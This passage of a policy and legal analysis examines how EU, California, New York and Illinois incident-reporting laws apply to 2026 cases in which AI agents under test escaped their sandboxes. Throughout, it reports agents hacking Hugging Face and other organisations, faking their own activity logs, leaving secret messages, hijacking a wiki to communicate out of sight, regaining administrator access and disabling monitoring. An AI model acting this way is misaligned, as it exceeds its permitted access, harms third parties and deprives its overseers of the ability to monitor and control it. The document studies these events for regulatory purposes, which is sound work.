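The exemption sensibly spares developers from documenting every experimental model they train. They discard most of these models, and documenting each one would be expensive and give regulators little useful information. However, Küsters points out that developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release, often with safeguards removed. Küsters suggests that AI follow the model of aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

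Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take the opposite view of this case in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, whose full title ends with "If We're Lucky". They conclude that OpenAI's breach was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

A second model would explain both parts of that conclusion. The unreleased research model drove the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, also took part. According to OpenAI, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reported a limited release on 26 June. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reported that the model was public by 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If the public release included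 the EU, the exemption for testing before release no longer covered GPT-5.6 Sol. Küsters' analysis has a serious gap because it mentions only the unreleased model.

OpenAI could argue that it was testing a version no customer could buy, with fewer safeguards than the commercial product. That is relevant to how the model behaved, but it is a weak argument against a duty to report. OpenAI itself identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, and if removing safeguards exempted a commercial model, developers could avoid reporting the tests most likely to go wrong.

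Another argument for reportability would also cover the research model. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the breach affected Hugging Face's real servers. But the phrase most naturally describes a trial that a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI planned no such trial. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit on the exemption applies when a model escapes a test environment and affects real systems, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

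A third argument is that the Code's signatories agree to report incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. For a model that is never released, this argument still depends on whether the Act covers the model at all. The Code is also voluntary, so it can't extend the Act to models that the legislators left out.

The argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest of the three, but it depends on the coincidence that OpenAI ran a commercial model in the same tests. If the research model had acted alone, it could have done most of the same damage, and OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting it. A similar event followed within days, on 19 July, when agents based on a different internal model, also not intended for release, regained administrator access to OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI described this in its August report, but it would be hard to show that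 this event alone required a report under the Act.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of models during testing. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It also informed the Commission before going public, according to the officials.

On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a similar test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

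Less information is available about Meta. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, a machine-written summary from the OECD's incident monitor, lists Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic and mentions an investigation by the state of Alabama. Huxiu includes Meta's Muse Spark among the models that reached outside systems during an evaluation. Neither source gives enough detail to judge whether Meta had anything to report.

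For each of these companies, the duty to report would depend on whether the model was already on the EU market and how much harm it did. The amount of harm was the main difficulty in another OpenAI case.

### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They produced about 18,000 posts over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the posts and published their findings. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the models behaved in ways their developer did not intend. The company promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks.

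Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership had by then known about the wiki for weeks. In its August account of the Hugging Face breach, the company mentioned that agents had sometimes used outside services to exchange messages during training, but it gave an invented example and did not name the wiki.

OpenAI then filed an incident report with the Commission, though it is unclear which rule required one. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the incident does not clearly fit any of the outcomes in the Act's definition. Taking over someone else's website could count as a cybersecurity breach, but it is doubtful that misusing an abandoned wiki is a serious one. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the models involved were on the market.

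OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution. By September the Commission could fine developers, and a company admits nothing by filing a report. A company already under scrutiny is better off filing an unnecessary report than arguing about a missing one. If other developers reason the same way, the AI Office will receive some reports that the law does not require. These reports would be useful, but they would depend on developers being cautious and knowing about the incident.

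It is also impossible to tell whether OpenAI reported on time, because the Commission would not say when it received the report. If the duty applied and OpenAI waited to report until it had publicly confirmed the incident, it probably missed the five-day deadline, and perhaps the fifteen-day one, because its leadership had already known for weeks. If it told the Commission privately in August, it may have complied fully with the Code.

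Both cases show how much the system relies on people and companies that have no role in reporting under the Act. Hugging Face was the victim of the first incident, and independent researchers exposed the second. The research organisation GovAI similarly notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own disclosures.

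### What the Commission did with the notifications

The Commission had received OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach by 21 July. Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers that received the AI Office's first information requests in August, although the Commission published no full list. In October the Commission asked both companies for details of the breaches themselves, and it sent more questions in November. On 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's public disclosure, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the answers.

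In the wiki case, the Commission's public response was mostly advice on how to write a report. Spokesman Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that developers must be precise about the measures they plan to take. The Commission announced no enforcement step, but Regnier said it remained in close contact with OpenAI.

The law did not require it to take one. Unlike a qualified alert, a developer's incident report does not start a two-week deadline for the AI Office. This is odd, because a developer's report may describe harm that has already happened, while an alert may be based on suspicion. A similar deadline for incident reports could require the Office to tell the developer within two weeks whether it had further questions, without requiring an investigation.

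GovAI notes that the EU rules also don't require an independent investigation. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI chose the dates they covered. An independent investigator with legal powers could have examined events from May onward and asked why the warnings did not reach the people running the July response. The AI Office could try to do this through an evaluation, but the uncertainty about unreleased models might limit what it could demand.

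Küsters wants the Commission to explain, either in the Code or in separate guidance, how developers should report serious incidents that occur in testing before release. That would help developers who want to comply, but it would not settle whether a developer that refuses must report, since guidance cannot override an exemption in the Act. Some lawmakers and legal experts have therefore asked whether the EU should update the Act itself, according to MLex.

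The Commission may test the limits of the exemption first. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not have to prove that either company reported too late or had to report at all. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risks covers internal research, and OpenAI could raise the same objection about its unreleased model.

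## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

In Europe, the dispute over the Hugging Face breach is mainly about whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model. That question hardly matters in California, where SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Cal OES, the state agency that receives incident reports, still judged that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. Under California's law, reporting depends mainly on how much harm an incident causes, and New York and Illinois have copied the law's definitions.

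### What developers must report

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the total includes computing power used for later fine-tuning. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, are "large frontier developers". Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large ones, so the state cannot use SB 53 to fine a start-up with a very capable model and little revenue for failing to report an incident.

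Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Falling share prices do not count as property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

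The law then defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

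Only the definition about deception can cover a near miss. The part of SB 53 that protects employees has its own, slightly wider list of critical safety incidents, which includes a theft of weights that damages property. An engineer whose job is to prevent such a theft is therefore working to prevent a "critical safety incident" that the company might never have to report.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, explains that law enforcement can respond faster than Cal OES. The developer would still have to report the incident to Cal OES within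 the 15 days.

That report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires updates.

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The state could learn of a risk before anything goes wrong, since the summaries are due whether or not an incident has occurred. However, the developer decides how to assess the risk and what to put in the summary.

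### What the state can do with a report

Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public, according to the code section on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. It can forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Members of the public cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law.

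Each year Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the State of California's register of agency reports. It may be very short, because few companies train models this large and there is no public sign that any incident in 2026 met the threshold.

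SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand documents, question a developer's staff or test a model, and it doesn't let any state body order a developer to change a model or stop running it. The most the state can do under this law is sue. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large frontier developer fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published safety framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3 percent.

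The provision on safety frameworks may be the most useful of these in practice. A developer that promises in its framework to stop a test after a serious alarm, and then carries on, breaks the law even if nobody is hurt and the event is not reportable. But the state has to find out first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI only after the breach had become public.

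### The Hugging Face breach under the four definitions

On 10 August 2026 the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES responsible for homeland security, told the committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

This is easy to confirm for three of the definitions. The ones about model weights and loss of control both require a death or bodily injury, and the agents did not hurt anyone. The definition about weights would therefore not apply even if the agents had used their administrator access to reach OpenAI's weights. The definition about loss of control does not apply even though OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents.

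The definition about catastrophic risk fits what happened more closely. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct it covers. However, nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that "harm" here means harm of any size, but that reading is strained because the materialisation of a catastrophic risk implies a catastrophe.

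The definition about deception is the difficult one because it doesn't require any harm. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster, gives one reason why the definition might still not apply. It describes the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. This is a weak reason for not reporting, because the exclusion's actual wording is narrower. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. As KQED puts it, the models were told to hack, but not to "leave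 the building". Some of the secret messages also date from training in May, before this test.

A better reason is the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law sets no baseline for the increase and no method for measuring it. OpenAI could argue that a limited theft of test answers shows little about the chance of a billion-dollar disaster. But agents that can hide their activity, escape a closed network and break into another company might do the same to a bank or a hospital. The second argument seems stronger, but a developer could believe the first in good faith, and the developer decides whether to report.

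Snow's conclusion is therefore clearly right for three definitions and debatable for the fourth. Cal OES may have reached it without some of the relevant evidence, because METR and Redwood Research published their report in late August, after the hearing.

If the breach was reportable, and the 15 days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack, the report was due by 4 August. The report might have added little to what OpenAI had already published. The reporting threshold matters more for events that a company doesn't publish. The day before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI announced that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. That escape harmed nobody, and OpenAI could probably have kept it from the state without breaking the law. KQED notes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how many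 similar events other companies have chosen not to mention.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, or OpenAI's takeover of the German wiki. At the hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If a company sends no incident reports, Cal OES cannot easily tell whether the company had no qualifying incidents or ignored the law.

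### Why the threshold is so high

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have let the attorney general seek an injunction. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill applied strict standards to the largest models regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

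Early versions of SB 53 were also stricter than the final law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They limited certain categories of critical safety incident to events that result in harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. However, they lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths, while the final law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

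Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even the narrowed bill, and three others, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, wanted further changes. Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI had lobbied against it, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

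Some reasons for a high threshold are unrelated to lobbying. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean the law to cover every security breach at an AI company. This is sensible because AI companies have ordinary break-ins and lost laptops, and reports about these are of little use to an emergency agency. The expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto had also advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning dangers beyond what society already accepts from earlier technology.

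But the breach differed from an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The Assembly committee itself gave autonomous hacking as an example of marginal risk, because large cyberattacks used to require a skilled computer scientist. It wrote that incident reports should help the state deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". The reporting duty doesn't serve that purpose well, because in most cases it begins only after someone has been hurt or after a billion dollars of damage. The state could have excluded lost laptops by asking whether a model had acted on its own against its developer's wishes, without also requiring an injury.

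Wiener defended SB 53 at first. In July he told KQED that he and the governor had worked hard to produce a "meaningful and impactful" bill, but that the work was not finished. By September he was more critical of the veto of SB 1047, telling Mission Local that critics had called the risks science fiction and "it turns out we were right". He believed that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, which is plausible because, by the committee's account, the bill's penalties extended to models that caused property damage or theft. It is harder to know whether the bill would have prevented the breach, as some of its supporters suggest, because an annual audit could easily have missed a message board that existed for two months.

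Not all opponents of SB 1047 have changed their minds. Ro Khanna, one of eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, told Mission Local that he had no regrets and that regulation should come from the federal government.

### Attempts to change the law

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the breach, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major developer to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It described these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

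The word "could" in OpenAI's definition improves on current law because it seems to include failed attacks. But the definition covers only third parties and only confidential information. It fits the Hugging Face breach almost exactly but leaves out much of what led up to it. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service involved no third party, and they stole nothing from the German wiki. A regulator using OpenAI's definition would still not have heard about either event. Monitoring also helps the state only if the developer has to report what it finds, but OpenAI's post, as Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe it, concentrated on monitoring and security.

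Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports the technology executive Darren Kimura's objection that large companies like OpenAI can absorb the cost of new safeguards, while smaller competitors may not be able to. OpenAI acknowledged that its own improvements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura's concern is a good reason to examine who would have to comply, but a weak argument against the proposal. A rule that suits OpenAI commercially can still be a good rule, and lawmakers could limit the most expensive duties to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with its safety frameworks.

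Lawmakers had not adopted OpenAI's proposal by early December 2026. Newsom instead signed two related bills. SB 813 provides for government-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of people and companies that audit AI. Neither bill requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Under SB 813, a company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving auditors, and the register starts in 2029.

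On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to speed up work on both laws and recommend further changes. The recommendations appeared on 18 November, 120 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. As summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, and mandatory independent testing during training and deployment. Developers would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

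If the legislature adopted all of these recommendations, California would go from having almost no power over a dangerous model to having more direct emergency powers than the EU. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. Lawmakers could make it apply sooner by adding an urgency clause, but that requires a two-thirds vote.

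When Mission Local asked about criticism of the veto, a spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the one that mattered in the summer of 2026.

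### Deciding which reports to read first

A wider definition would bring Cal OES more reports, and someone would have to sort them. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats the definition's width as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the state make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They expect more capable models to gain unauthorised access to outside systems more often and with worse consequences.

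The study regards SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify it. That verification is mostly missing for incident reports, because Cal OES can read what a developer sends but cannot ask for the logs. Sorting the reports better will not help much if they contain only a date and a short statement, because an official could not tell from them whether an agent still had access to someone else's network.

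The only rule SB 53 gives Cal OES for sorting reports is to put developers' reports before the public's, which is a poor guide to urgency. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, but under SB 53 a report from Hugging Face could have counted as one from the public, which Cal OES was free to ignore. A simple improvement would be for Cal OES to look first at any report, from anyone, about a model that may still be acting outside its developer's control. This wouldn't require a new law. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie study at Oxford, now works at Cal OES, so at least one person there has thought about the problem.

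### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after difficult negotiations. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise used much of California's wording but kept some of New York's provisions. The final amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

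Illinois followed with its own law in early July 2026. Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template, and mandatory outside audits as the most notable addition in Illinois.

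| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
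| Receiving office | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Rule-making | Cal OES may recognise equivalent federal standards | The office may issue regulations | The agency designates equivalent federal standards |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million each | Civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek |
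| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with most duties by 2028 |

The shorter deadline was one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*. The events of July show why it could matter. If the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which responders discovered on 5 July, had counted as a critical safety incident, California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour deadline would have been 8 July, three days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

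But the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four definitions as SB 53, including the requirements of death, injury or catastrophe. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed has them too. A developer that decided it had nothing to report in California could reach the same decision faster in the other two states.

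New York's office can issue regulations, so it could perhaps explain when a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It could not remove the injury requirement from the other definitions, because that requirement is in the law itself.

New York also gives its regulator slightly more control over the flow of information. A large frontier developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, while in California it can choose another reasonable schedule itself. In New York the developer must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years, and name three contacts for official questions. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the developer has to supply the information the office requires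 and pay its share of the office's costs, rather than show that its model is safe. Illinois has a similar rule from January 2027.

The audits in Illinois do the most to check what developers report about themselves. Under the Senate's version, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. By comparison, Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research had to agree not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded to the breach.

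The audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency, not the separate section that requires companies to report incidents. An auditor would check whether the company follows its own process for identifying incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported each one to the state. An annual audit is also too slow to alert regulators to an incident that is still going on.

Supporters can fairly reply that these laws are only a start. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three states for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for letting developers design their own tests and safeguards. It is a weaker defence of the incident definitions, which are themselves detailed rules and which the technology overtook within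 seven months of SB 53 taking effect.

Some states may stop receiving these reports. All three laws let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting once the state has recognised one. California would not require that standard to include reports to the state, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports from companies that chose to follow it. New York would still get copies, because its law requires developers to send them when they report to federal authorities. Illinois would recognise a federal standard only if it also required independent audits. There is no comprehensive federal AI law yet, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Moses adds that California's laws are among the targets of a Justice Department task force on AI litigation.

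## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach even though Cal OES had concluded that the company did not have to report it. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The case relies on unfair competition and public nuisance, general areas of law that long predate frontier AI and do not require a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage.

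### From investigation to complaint

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. The breach was already public, so his office did not depend on an incident report.

On 30 September the office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, and announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. On the day of the subpoena, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models. In some cases, the models had bypassed an organisation's security controls or may have disrupted its online service.

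A subpoena of this kind is weaker than an EU information request in one respect, because the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce it if a company withholds information, while the European Commission can impose a fine itself. Bonta sued over OpenAI's underlying conduct 47 days after serving the subpoena. The lawsuit gives the state another way to obtain evidence, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses.

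By early December there was no public sign of a hearing, a ruling or a formal answer from OpenAI. The company normally has 30 days to respond after it receives the complaint, so its answer was probably not yet due. The latest development was a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

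### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", so it still has to prove them.

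The complaint's central allegation is that the breach was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive, removed safeguards that the public versions have, tested the models in an environment with exploitable flaws, and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's August account of the missed warnings supports much of this.

The complaint is less convincing about how OpenAI found out that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned this only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI credited an internal alarm in its August report, so its lawyers will probably contest the state's version.

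The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The exchange was private, and the state does not explain what counts as a loss of control. One case might be an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website or hundreds of agents attacking another company. The figure is still important because the state obtained it through an ordinary investigation. As far as the public knows, SB 53 had produced nothing comparable in more than ten months.

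The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. It says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI may have had good reasons for some redactions, such as protecting the organisations its models had attacked. It is less clear why it could not describe the incidents when it was able to count more than 80 of them.

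### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The company cites a detailed technical report, an independent report that it commissioned, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards, and a framework for disclosing misalignment. It also says it has cooperated constructively with Bonta's office.

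These steps matter for how a judge should treat the company now, but they do less to answer the allegations about what happened before July. The independent report is weak evidence on those allegations because METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

OpenAI also objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta have shown that the problem exists at those companies too. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same unfair competition law. The incidents in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) include a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police and an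 OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

Bonta may yet bring other cases. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in late September he said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Prosecutors and regulators can also start with the company against which they have the best evidence, so the objection is probably a weak legal defence. It is a better argument about the remedy, because a court order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, which could go on testing their models as before.

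### What unfair competition law requires

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state has to prove only one of the three.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so the state would need to identify that law and prove the violation. Creating a public nuisance could qualify. California's computer crime law may be hard to use because it mainly punishes people who knowingly access a system without permission, and OpenAI could argue that no employee knew what the agents were doing to Hugging Face until the attack was over.

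To show fraud under this law, the state has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive their audience. It does not have to prove that the company intended to lie or that a customer lost money. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it did not use its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on the tests that led to the breach. If its assurances were as specific as the state suggests, this is good evidence that they were misleading. If they were closer to a general promise to take safety seriously, a judge might find them too vague to deceive anyone.

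Unfairness is the least predictable of the three, because California courts have used different legal tests for it. One weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. OpenAI could argue that tests of hacking ability are useful, and that it has to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. But the state objects to running such tests without enough containment and monitoring. That distinction is persuasive, but the law contains no technical standard for how much is enough. A judge would have to decide afterwards, and developers could fairly complain that they had no way to know the answer beforehand.

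The attorney general has an advantage over the nonprofit groups because the state can sue without showing any loss of its own. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

### What public nuisance requires

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as something that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The state must prove that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI caused or helped cause it. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI broke a safety rule, so a public nuisance claim can cover a dangerous activity that no legislator anticipated.

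Traditional public nuisance cases concern things like polluted water and blocked roads, but California's courts have applied the law more broadly. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, knowing that it was dangerous. Bonta similarly argues that OpenAI understood what its models could do and tested them anyway.

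The lead paint was still on people's walls, but the attack on Hugging Face ended in July, so the state has to show a continuing danger. It can point to the other incidents and to OpenAI's own recent findings. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites two of these findings. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

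The number of people affected is also open to argument. The 100 organisations that OpenAI notified could be a "considerable number", especially if many people relied on their services. The state's larger claim is that the tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them. So far, though, most of those people have faced a risk but no actual interference. The nuisance claim may depend on whether a court accepts such a risk as a substantial interference in itself.

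### Why SB 53 was not the main ground

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance section of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. If California had sued OpenAI for failing to report the breach, OpenAI's lawyers could have quoted Cal OES in the company's defense.

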